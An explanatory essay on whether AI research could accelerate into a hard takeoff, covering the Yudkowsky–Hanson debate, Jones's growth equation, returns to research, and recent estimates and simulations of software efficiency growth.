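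Naam's example therefore refutes the idea that every superhuman system that improves itself must take off, but it is much weaker evidence about a system whose researchers can be copied. Intel's later history does support Hanson. Intel had decades to compound its advantage, yet it lost its lead in chip manufacturing to the Taiwanese company TSMC in the late 2010s.

### When the researcher becomes part of the loop

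Yudkowsky's main reply was that all these examples share something that AI would change. He separated the causes of progress into levels. People solve particular problems, such as how to build a bridge, by using knowledge, such as the theory of gravity. They acquire knowledge with what he called metaknowledge, which includes mathematics and the scientific method. The algorithms of the human brain, which natural selection produced, underlie all of these.

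In human history, the upper levels improved one another. Farming, for example, supported more people and let some of them specialise in inventing things. The brain's algorithms stayed roughly constant, at least for the past ten thousand years. According to Yudkowsky, the historical record therefore shows that a fixed kind of brain can produce exponential or slightly faster growth as its knowledge accumulates, but not what happens when research produces a better researcher.

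An AI could close this gap. Yudkowsky's example was an AI that is asked to design a better way to store and retrieve memories, which it treats as an ordinary programming problem. If its own memory uses the old method, it can install the new one in itself and work on the next problem with a better memory. A scientist who discovers something new about memory can't install the discovery in their own brain.

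Yudkowsky illustrated the difference by returning to Intel. Suppose that the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, so that faster chips made them think faster. Let t be calendar time and y the amount of thinking the engineers have done. For human engineers the two are the same, and chip speed grows exponentially, as e^t. For engineers who run on the chips, speed depends on how much thinking they have done, and it also determines how quickly they do more:

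dy/dt = e^y, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

The amount of thinking grows without bound as t approaches C, a finite date. This is the case in the table in which people and factories speed up too, with the first doubling taking 18 months, the next 9 and the one after that 4.5. Yudkowsky says that engineers "running on computers" are very different from engineers "using computers". If engineers running on computers received chips six doublings ahead of their time, their progress would become 64 times faster, whereas he guessed that a slightly larger jump would save human engineers one month in 18.

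Yudkowsky did not think this would really happen, and the model leaves out the gains in intelligence he considered most important, since its engineers only become faster. Hanson objected that the model was extremely stark and omitted features of even the simplest models of economic growth. The objection has some force, because Yudkowsky had to assume that robots, factories and customers would all speed up along with the engineers. If the factories still took 15 months, growth would again be steady. Software research comes closer to Yudkowsky's example than chipmaking does because it needs no new factories, although it still needs computing power for experiments.

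Hanson also questioned whether changing the mind that does the research was so different from earlier innovations. Many innovations have let people improve things they previously had to accept as they were. Each one opened up new ways to grow, but they very rarely changed the rate of growth. He later compared minds to cities. A city works well because its people have got many details right, and no grand theory would let a planner build a city from scratch that was vastly better than all the others. If minds are similar, an AI that could rewrite itself freely would still have to find its improvements one by one.

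Yudkowsky drew his evidence that minds can improve quickly from evolution. Natural selection searches slowly and without intelligence for better designs, yet it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size. He concluded that the search for better brains had not run into diminishing returns, at least up to the human level.

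This is reasonable evidence that human intelligence is not close to some natural barrier, but it has two weaknesses. Selection for intelligence may have become stronger in our ancestors, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, which could hide diminishing returns. Evolution also rewards survival and reproduction, which are poor measures of research ability. When Yudkowsky announced his 2013 report on the same subject, he treated brain growth as evidence that larger brains brought increasing returns in *fitness*, presumably because their wiring had improved, and not as direct evidence of how intelligence rises with brain size.

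Yudkowsky has the better argument about what history can show. Centuries of growth with the same kind of brain are a poor guide to a loop that improves the researcher. For the same reason, he cannot use history to show that such a loop would be fast, and he accepted that it might achieve almost nothing. EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, could modify its own rules for finding better rules, but it stalled after making some progress.

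Since 2008, companies have started building researchers of this kind. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that the effective workforce of each leading AI laboratory would grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands, and then hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Most of these workers would be AI systems that became more capable every month. This is only a forecast, but each new model can take over some of the research on the next one, which was never true of Intel's engineers.

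### Whether one project could outgrow the rest

Yudkowsky remarked that most critics of a hard takeoff object to the idea that it would be fast, whereas Hanson objected to the idea that it would be local. Hanson mainly doubted that one small group could leave everybody else behind. He listed factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads are larger when past success makes further success easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when competitors can copy one another, share technical standards or buy what they need from one another. Hanson thought that farming and industry had spread their benefits fairly widely mainly because information about them leaked.

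He also thought that futurists habitually overestimate self-sufficiency. In a 1999 essay that he reused in the debate, he argued that small isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade do too, and remain far ahead. Hall's advice that an AI should specialise and buy whatever else it needs is based on the same idea. Hanson wrote that one group could take over only if progress in its field depended solely on advances the group could keep making by itself, and if that field alone were powerful enough to dominate everything else.

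Yudkowsky accepted much of this. He agreed that a group gains less from its own improvements if most of its progress comes from outside. He thought that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because the Soviets would have had no factories to make more. A machine that could copy itself and build its own power supply would be far more dangerous. A project can gain more from each improvement if it contains more of its own supply chain and research.

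He also argued that a given lead is worth more when everything moves faster. If software copies of human researchers ran at 10,000 times human speed, a 50-minute lead would be worth about a year of thinking, and a one-day lead about 27 years.

The same arithmetic works for AI software. Cunningham and colleagues report that the time needed to train GPT-2 fell 700-fold over seven years, which means that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every nine months. The table shows how much more efficient the leader's software would be than a rival's if the rival stayed a fixed number of months behind.

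| Time for efficiency to double | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

At the past pace of efficiency gains, a rival six months behind could make up the difference with 60 percent more computing power. If efficiency doubled every month, the rival would need 64 times as much, which no rival is likely to have. A small lead could therefore become decisive, but only after progress had accelerated a great deal. Rivals might also learn to copy faster, since they would have their own AI researchers. The leader would still have better ones, so copying would probably speed up less than discovery.

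Rivals have sometimes copied AI advances quickly. OpenAI previewed o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. About four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a comparable model with open weights (anyone could download and run it), although OpenAI had been working on o1 for some time before the preview. Information also spreads when researchers change jobs or publish papers, and rivals can train their own models on a public model's answers.

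A laboratory can stop some of these leaks by not releasing its best model. OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture with an internal model, so outsiders learned what the model could do but couldn't use it. Comparing only released models can therefore understate the leader's advantage. But rivals were not obviously far behind, since Anthropic's Claude Fable helped to refute the Jacobian conjecture in the same year. The two problems were different, so we can't use the results to estimate how many months separated the companies.

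A lab that keeps a model secret also gives up the income it could earn from customers. OpenAI and Anthropic need that income because they rent most of their hardware. Their suppliers can raise prices or sell the same chips to rivals, so some of the gains from a breakthrough would go to other companies. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that ordinary computers did most of their own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialised machines, and offered this as a hint that self-sufficiency might be efficient. But AI users now send their questions to distant data centres full of specialised chips.

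But dependence on suppliers takes time to slow a laboratory down. A company with as much hardware as OpenAI could run a software loop for three months without getting another chip. This dependence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one laboratory could outgrow the world economy over several years, but it gives little reason to doubt that the laboratory could improve its software very quickly for a few months.

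How much a lead matters also depends on how long the takeoff lasts. According to *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a commentary on Davidson's report, Davidson's central estimate for a capabilities takeoff, from 20 percent to full automation of cognitive tasks, was 2.9 years, with an 80 percent range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. A rival six months behind would overlap with the leader for most of a 2.9-year takeoff, but if the takeoff lasted 0.8 years, or about ten months, the leader would be more than halfway through before the rival began.

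The companies' expectations could change the outcome too. Yudkowsky thought AI might progress in such large jumps that one project could pull ahead even if everyone had shared their work until then. Hanson replied that people can turn any new technology into a winner-take-all race by expecting one, because competitors who fear losing everything stop trading and sharing. That would remove the leaks and mutual dependence that normally keep leads small.

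But a hard takeoff does not require a single winner. Yudkowsky pointed out that many AI projects could trade improvements, advance together and leave humanity behind. Hanson's evidence about leaks and trade is therefore a better guide to how many companies would take part in a takeoff than to how fast it would be. Leaks might even speed it up, since each laboratory could build on the others' discoveries.

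## When a research loop speeds up, holds steady or fades

A hard takeoff needs a research loop that keeps getting faster, however many companies take part. Economists use a standard equation to compare the extra research that better AI does with the growing difficulty of making new discoveries.

### Jones's growth equation

The economist Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies. Several recent models of recursive self-improvement start from it:

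dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

In the AI version, A is algorithmic efficiency and dA/dt is the flow of new improvements. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two symbols are the important ones:

- λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many improvements. If λ is 0.6, they produce only 52 percent more, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
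- β (beta) shows how quickly improvements become harder to find.

The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 percent every time efficiency doubles. With λ at 0.6, keeping the growth rate steady requires 78 percent more researchers each time efficiency doubles. The chip industry kept adding researchers for decades to maintain its pace, and Cunningham and colleagues note that agriculture and other traditional industries have also needed ever more research effort.

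The ratio λ/β is the return to research, r. If doubling the number of researchers doubles software efficiency, r is 1, and if it quadruples efficiency, r is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). Ho and Whitfill consider the data behind existing estimates of r flawed, so the values below are only illustrations.

### When AI does the research

In the original equation, researchers are people, and better software does not create more of them. Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labour then depends on the laboratory's computing power, C, and on how efficiently its software uses it:

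L = C × A

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With computing power fixed, there are three possibilities:

- If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and the growth rate rises as A rises. This is self-sustaining acceleration.
- If λ equals β, r is exactly 1 and the growth rate stays constant, so efficiency grows exponentially.
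- If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the growth rate falls as A rises.

The workforce calculation shows why the threshold is 1. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, keeping up the pace takes 78 percent more labour for each doubling of efficiency. That doubling also doubles the AI workforce, so progress speeds up. If β were 0.75, keeping up the pace would take 138 percent more labour, so doubling the AI workforce would not be enough and progress would slow.

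Even in that case progress never stops. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that diminishing returns in Jones's equation can slow growth but can't bring it to a halt. The equation has no ceiling, and anyone who thinks software has one must add it separately. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is a different number but has the same threshold of 1.)

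The substitution L = C × A is a strong assumption. An improvement that makes a model cheaper to train does not always make it cheaper to run, and AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. The assumption is conservative in one respect, because it lets the number of AI researchers grow but not their intelligence. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also do research on making itself smarter.

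### How long the doublings take

Self-sustaining acceleration can be quite slow. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2. Each time efficiency doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^0.1, or about 7 percent, so the next doubling takes about 93 percent as long. If the first doubling takes one unit of time, all the doublings together take

1 + 0.93 + 0.87 + 0.81 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.933) ≈ 15 units

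If the first doubling takes a month, efficiency in theory becomes infinite after 15 months. If the first doubling takes six months, that happens after about seven and a half years.

The table compares four values of r, keeping λ at 0.6. A thousandfold gain is about ten doublings.

| r | Each doubling compared with the one before | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes 1 month | Thousandfold gain if the first doubling takes 6 months |
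|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 11% longer | 17 months | 8.3 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 7% shorter | 7.5 months | 3.7 years |
| 2 | 19% shorter | 4.7 months | 2.3 years |

A fading loop that starts quickly can reach a large efficiency gain well before an accelerating loop that starts slowly. With r at 0.8 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency rises a thousandfold in 17 months. With r at 1.2 and a first doubling of six months, the same gain takes more than twice as long. The second loop would accelerate only gradually, with its tenth doubling still taking about half as long as its first.

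Starting speed therefore matters at least as much as r over this range. Algorithmic efficiency has recently doubled about every nine months, so research would have to become nine times faster to start with a doubling a month. If λ is 0.6, that takes about 39 times as much research labour. The leading laboratories employ around 10,000 people, so they would need the equivalent of about 390,000. Epoch AI's central estimate was that OpenAI could run 7 million AI workers in 2025, which would be enough if those workers can do the whole job and experiments don't slow them down.

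The value of r alone also doesn't determine how sharply the loop accelerates. The loop accelerates when λ − β is positive, and a larger difference makes it accelerate more sharply. If λ were 0.3 and β were 0.25, r would still be 1.2, but each doubling would take 97 percent as long as the one before. All the doublings together would then take 29 times as long as the first, about twice the figure in the main example.

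A ceiling on software efficiency could also end the process early. If software could improve only sixteenfold, the loop that starts with a one-month doubling would reach that limit in less than four months and then stop. That would be very fast, but might not be enough to reach far superhuman ability. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) based its estimate of the ceiling partly on people's guesses about how far efficiency could rise beyond that of the human brain. Davidson later agreed with critics that the uncertainty was much larger than the paper's simulations allowed, and that very dramatic explosions were more likely than it had estimated. A wider range could also include lower ceilings, so the correction does not clearly favour a hard takeoff over a short burst.

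### Several loops at once

The r condition applies when AI does all the research and nothing else limits it. Cunningham and colleagues derived a more general condition that also applies when people still do some of the research. They draw the research process as a set of arrows, each showing how one quantity affects another, and give each arrow an elasticity. They multiply the elasticities along each loop to get its strength, then add up the strengths of all the loops. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1.

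Their basic model has two loops. One runs directly from existing algorithms to new improvements, because today's methods make the next ones easier or harder to find. In Jones's equation, its strength is 1 − β. The other runs through AI's own abilities: more efficient algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds more improvements. The condition is

direct loop + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on new improvements) > 1

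In the example where r is 1.2, the direct loop has a strength of 0.5. A 1 percent rise in efficiency gives 1 percent more AI labour, which produces 0.6 percent more improvements, so the AI loop has a strength of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The two strengths add up to 1.1, so the research loop speeds up.

Suppose instead that people still do much of the work, and a 1 percent rise in efficiency adds only 0.5 percent to total research labour. The AI loop falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 and the total to 0.8. Progress now fades, even though λ, β and r have not changed. For progress to accelerate with these numbers, a 1 percent rise in efficiency must add more than about 0.83 percent to total research labour. So an estimate of r above 1 is not enough to show that today's laboratories are accelerating by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the loop below the threshold, though getting stronger.

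Because the elasticities within a loop are multiplied, one weak link weakens the whole loop. If AI had thousands of good ideas but the laboratory could test hardly any of them, the last elasticity would be close to zero, and making the AI cleverer would not help much. The strengths of separate loops are added, so several weak loops can together bring the total above 1. In the example with a total of 0.8, more efficient software might also let the laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. If that loop had a strength of 0.25, the total would rise to 1.05.

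Simple addition works only if algorithmic efficiency is the one stock that builds up. If income also pays for a growing stock of chips and data, the calculation requires a matrix of how strongly each stock adds to the others.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a similar threshold by a different route. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other, and Burtsev defined a similar reproduction number for research:

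reproduction number = (a × χ) ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, the number is 0.75, and the effect of each improvement fades over later rounds. If the laboratory became better at checking and adopting AI's ideas and χ rose to 0.8, the number would be 1.2, and improvements would amplify one another even though the AI's abilities were unchanged.

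In Burtsev's basic model, more money, chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they speed up both the gains and the depletion of easy ideas. Fast progress on benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a loop has become self-sustaining. Observers could also miss a self-sustaining loop at first, because one just above the threshold initially looks almost the same as ordinary progress.

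Burtsev's model also shows how leaks between companies could speed up a takeoff. If two identical laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work and gain another 0.4 from each other's discoveries, their combined reproduction number is 1.1. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

### Growth spurts

An AI system has many parts, including the neural network's design, the choice of training data and the low-level code that runs calculations on chips. AI will probably help improve some of these much more than others, although the discussion so far has assumed that it improves all software evenly. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows down again.

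Suppose a training run takes 100 hours of computing, and AI can improve the methods behind 90 of those hours but not the other 10. When AI doubles the efficiency of its part, the run takes 55 hours. Another doubling reduces it to 32.5 hours, and a third to about 21. Overall efficiency rises by 82 percent, then 69 percent, then 53 percent, although AI doubles the efficiency of its part each time. As in Thorstad's example, the run can never become more than ten times faster.

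The slowdown begins long before that limit is close. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, the 10 hours that AI cannot improve prevent any acceleration in overall efficiency, even though r is 1.2. If β were 0.3, making r 2, overall progress would accelerate only until efficiency reached about 1.9 times its starting level. These results assume that nobody improves the methods behind those 10 hours, which is too pessimistic for a laboratory with human researchers. But they show that a small unimproved part can matter a great deal when the loop is only slightly above its threshold.

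A spurt can also end because a component is nearly as good as it can be. If the code that runs a model uses 50 percent of a chip's theoretical capacity, perfect code would only double the model's speed. Other algorithms have improved by several factors of ten and may still have much room to improve.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI will help most where ideas are easy to test. A laboratory can quickly measure whether new code makes a model run faster. Testing whether a new network design is better takes much more computing, because the laboratory has to train a model with it. Early acceleration could therefore come mostly from components that are easy to test, and be weak evidence about progress on the harder ones. A second acceleration could follow if AI then learned to improve whatever was holding progress back.

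Burtsev simulated loops approaching a fixed ceiling. In these simulations, human-level AI is halfway to the ceiling and superintelligence is four-fifths of the way. Progress becomes harder as the remaining distance shrinks, and a gain in AI ability takes six months to speed up research. The table gives the highest reproduction number in each simulation, calculated from Burtsev's formula, and the time from human-level AI to superintelligence.

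| Highest reproduction number | From human-level AI to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 72 years |
| 0.2 | 53 years |
| 1.1 | 12 years |
| 2.1 | 2.7 years |
| 5.3 | 5 months |

Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different kinds of behaviour, and most of them lack direct evidence, but the pattern is still useful. Even feedback too weak to sustain itself shortened the transition by almost 20 years. In the third case, the reproduction number rose above 1 and fell below it again well before human-level AI, but the early lead still cut the later transition from 72 years to 12. Only the strongest feedback produced anything like a hard takeoff, and that required a reproduction number far above 1.

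The ceiling in these simulations applies to one approach to AI. A new type of network or training method could raise it and start another period of acceleration. Progress might then come in several bursts with slower years between them.

### The time each round takes

Jones's equation is also unrealistic in that every improvement immediately helps to find the next one. In practice, a laboratory has to test an idea, train a model that uses it and put the model to work. These steps determine the loop's generation time, as factory work did in chipmaking.

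Suppose we add the delay to the example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of one month. The AI researchers make discoveries continuously, but the laboratory replaces them with a better version only once every three months. A thousandfold gain then takes about 12 months instead of 7.5. With a new version every six months, it takes about 16. After 15 months, when efficiency would be infinite under the original equation, the laboratory with three-month rounds has improved its software about 6,000-fold, so growth with the delay is finite but still fast.

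Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if generation times shrink toward zero. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any finite period, and each makes only a finite improvement.

The generation time also has to shrink quickly enough. Suppose round n takes 12/n months, so that the first round takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 4 and the fourth 3. The rounds become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit. A hundred rounds take more than five years, and a thousand take seven and a half. If each round instead takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. Efficiency would then become infinite within two years, even if each round added only the same small amount. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop like this in 1985, and Yudkowsky's engineers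 running on their own chips are another example.

Ord thinks generation times are highly unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced method of chip manufacturing takes decades, and designing a better way to train a large model takes months. An AI agent can rewrite its own scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds. But there is a limit to how much a better scaffold can help the same model, so the fastest loop probably runs out of improvements early.

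This is a good argument against infinite growth but a weaker one against a hard takeoff. Suppose the generation time stays fixed at six months per round, and efficiency doubles once in the first round, twice in the second, four times in the third and so on. After five rounds, or two and a half years, efficiency has risen about two-billion-fold, including more than 65,000-fold in the last six months.

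A hard takeoff depends on how short the rounds can become and how much each one achieves. If each round improves efficiency by 10 percent, a thousandfold gain takes 73 rounds. That is about six years with monthly rounds, 17 months with weekly ones and ten weeks with daily ones. In Burtsev's model, these two factors limit growth however much research effort a laboratory adds. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month delay, a small lead can grow by at most 50 percent every six months.

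### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In Jones's equation, growth that is faster than exponential always reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord showed that this happens because the exponent on A is constant. If the flow of improvements is instead proportional to A × log A, growth is still faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. The number of doublings grows exponentially, so efficiency grows as the exponential of an exponential.

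This could happen if each AI researcher's productivity rose slowly as the research community grew, in line with the logarithm of its size. In 2003 the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this kind of growth to the infinite kind, because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. In continuous models, it requires a rather special balance that crowding or harder-to-find ideas could easily upset. But if each round takes a minimum amount of time, any faster-than-exponential growth must be of this kind, so Ord regards it as the normal case.

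Ord expects a real intelligence explosion to pass through several phases. Efficiency first grows exponentially at the speed of human research. As AI takes over, the rounds of research get shorter and the growth rate rises. When the rounds can't get shorter, growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, and eventually it levels off near some ceiling. The growth rate rises only in the second phase, but the third could be the fastest and might contain most of the gain.

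Whether AI is improving "faster than exponentially" can depend on how progress is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same progress is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Even if a measure goes to infinity, AI's abilities may still be limited. METR's time horizon estimates how long a task AI can complete, judged by the time it takes a person. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR tests, but the AI could still be worse than people at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

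Observers also cannot tell from a limited period whether growth is heading for infinity, because that depends on what happens at levels nobody has reached. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would stay finite forever, although many people would see it as the start of an explosion towards infinity. It would still pass a thousand times its starting level in the fourteenth month.

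## How quickly AI research runs into diminishing returns

Once AI does all the research on its own software, progress speeds up only if the return to research, r, is above 1. Economists have good evidence on how returns diminish in older industries. Estimates for AI software are newer and much less certain, and they range from below 1 to above it.

### The record in other industries

The standard study, *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), tests whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a field improving at a fixed percentage rate. It defines research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers, so the count includes spending on equipment and gives less weight to weaker recruits, who earn less.

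Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014. In the working-paper version of the study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) added up research spending by 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, and found that research effort grew 18-fold over the same period. Because the growth rate stayed the same, research productivity fell by a factor of 18, halving about every ten years. The fall was between eightfold and 26-fold, depending on which of the industry's spending they counted.

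Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity also fell in other fields, by about 5 percent a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell at more than 85 percent of the companies in their sample. Growth could still be easy to sustain if people kept inventing new kinds of product as the old ones ran out of improvements, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy. Research effort there had grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while the economy's productivity growth had slowed slightly.

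Falling research productivity does not rule out a hard takeoff, because r can still be above 1. Between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r for chips was about 5. Each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the one before. If each doubling had also doubled the number of chip researchers, their number would have grown much faster than the effort required.

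The economy as a whole had a much lower return. Research effort grew by 4.3 percent a year, so if productivity grew by 1 to 2 percent a year, r was about 0.2 to 0.5. Most industries need more researchers every year to keep improving at the same rate, but they differ greatly in how many more they need.

### Estimates for software

The usual shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, as in the chip example. It works if both have grown steadily for some time. If a field suddenly stopped hiring, its researchers would still make discoveries, and the shortcut would give an infinite r.

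In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho compared the shortcut with statistical methods that fit Jones's equation to a field's history and allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. One such jump came in 2020, when the chess program Stockfish began to use neural networks. The table gives the paper's central estimates for five kinds of software, as collected by the research group Forethought in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

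| Type of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within given limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (checking whether logical conditions can all be true) | 3.5 |

Image recognition has the best data and is the most relevant to modern AI. Its efficiency doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Even with this data, the 90 percent range for r is 0.8 to 2.4, and it would be wider if it included uncertainty about how to count researchers.

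Those doubts are serious, partly because the estimate of r depends on which researchers are counted. For a chess program, they could be the few people who work on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. A narrow group tends to grow faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in effort makes r look smaller. In the chip data, counting only Intel's research raises the growth in effort from 18-fold to 347-fold and lowers r from about 5 to about 2.5. Erdil and colleagues also found that the data often could not rule out that the number of researchers made no difference to progress.

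Forethought judged that r for AI software was probably between 1 and 4. It set this range above most of the measured values because those values leave out new abilities and techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training. It then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware stops growing. The measurements cover only the efficiency of older kinds of software. The adjustments to them are judgements, and each could change the result by a factor of about two.

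### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden made these adjustments one at a time, so it is easier to see how they reached their central estimate of 1.2.

| Step | r after this step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Start with image recognition | 1.4 | Data |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 | Judgement, drawing on small experiments and studies of human productivity |
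| Developers also improve models after initial training | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design new methods for | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured doubling times, 9 and 16 months |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 | Judgement about how far software is from its limits |

A single step in the estimate can decide whether progress accelerates, which requires a value above 1. The estimate falls from 1.2 to about 0.6 without the doubling for more capable AI, and rises to about 2.1 without the reduction for larger computers. Davidson and Houlden allowed for this with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three on either side of 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, nearly 60 percent of that range lies above 1, which is why they estimate a 60 percent chance that progress accelerates.

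Davidson and Houlden's simulation begins when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast. This multiplies the amount of thinking by 900, but they expected software progress to speed up by much less, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. When five AI researchers were asked for a single overall figure, their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software. When the researchers estimated each source of improvement separately, the total came to 28-fold. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a median below these three estimates partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

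They also assumed that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a limit, and that r would fall steadily to zero along the way. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range, progress would begin to slow after software had improved by about two orders of magnitude.

They reported the results in years of AI progress at the recent pace. Half of that progress came from software and half from more computing power. Three such years separated GPT-2 from the first version of ChatGPT. The simulation holds computing power fixed, so all progress has to come from software, and three years of overall progress takes six years' worth of software progress. The table compares their results with what would happen if the initial speed-up stayed constant.

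| Outcome | Chance in the simulation | Chance if the initial speed-up simply continued |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years' progress within 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| 10 years' progress within 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years' progress within 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years' progress within 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a full year, feedback hardly changes the odds, because the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down roughly cancel out. The one-year results depend almost entirely on the initial speed-up, which is estimated from surveys and rough calculations. Feedback matters much more over four months, when it doubles the chance of three years' progress and makes ten years' progress possible.

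Three years' progress in four months, starting from AI as good as the best human researchers, would probably produce AI that was clearly superhuman in many fields, though it might not be far superhuman. Ten years' progress in four months would be a hard takeoff by almost any standard, and it has about a one in eight chance of happening in the simulation. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers.

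### How fast AI software is improving

Cunningham and colleagues used the shortcut to estimate r for today's leading laboratories. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, based on a 2024 study of pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a language model's training. For research effort, they averaged the growth of staff and computing power, weighted by how much companies spend on each. Staff had grown two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. Outsiders do not know how the companies divide their spending, but the weights matter little if both inputs grow at about the same rate. With efficiency and effort both tripling every year, r is 1.

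Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, made a much higher estimate of software progress in February 2026. He thought that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, once improvements after pretraining were included. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings and a tripling is 1.6, so if research effort still triples every year,

r = 3.3 ÷ 1.6 ≈ 2.1

His 80 percent range was from twofold to fiftyfold a year, which gives an r anywhere from 0.6 to 3.6.

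These values measure the return when staff and computing power grow together, so they are not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's r, which measures the return to extra thinking while computing power stays fixed. If each input contributes half, as they assumed, an r of 2.1 becomes about 1.05, and an r of 1 becomes 0.5. Even tenfold yearly progress would then put the software loop only just above its threshold.

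Estimates of software progress differ so much because the data are poor. Researchers need to know how much computing power each model took to train, how capable it is and when it came out. But companies often keep the computing power secret, and models soon reach the top of the benchmarks that measure capability. One method tracks how much computing power successive models needed to reach a given level of capability. Because there are only a few models at each level, the results can be absurd. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computing power. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise more than 200-million-fold.

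Other researchers fit a statistical model to many AI systems at once, but this requires assumptions about how software improves. Ho's earlier work assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill showed that this assumption could make the estimated growth several times too fast or too slow. Developers may also train models to do well on particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is.

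Ho still thought efficiency was probably improving severalfold each year, because quite different methods led to this conclusion. One simple comparison is between GPT-3, from 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model did much better on a broad multiple-choice exam. The improvement implies that efficiency rose two- to fivefold a year.

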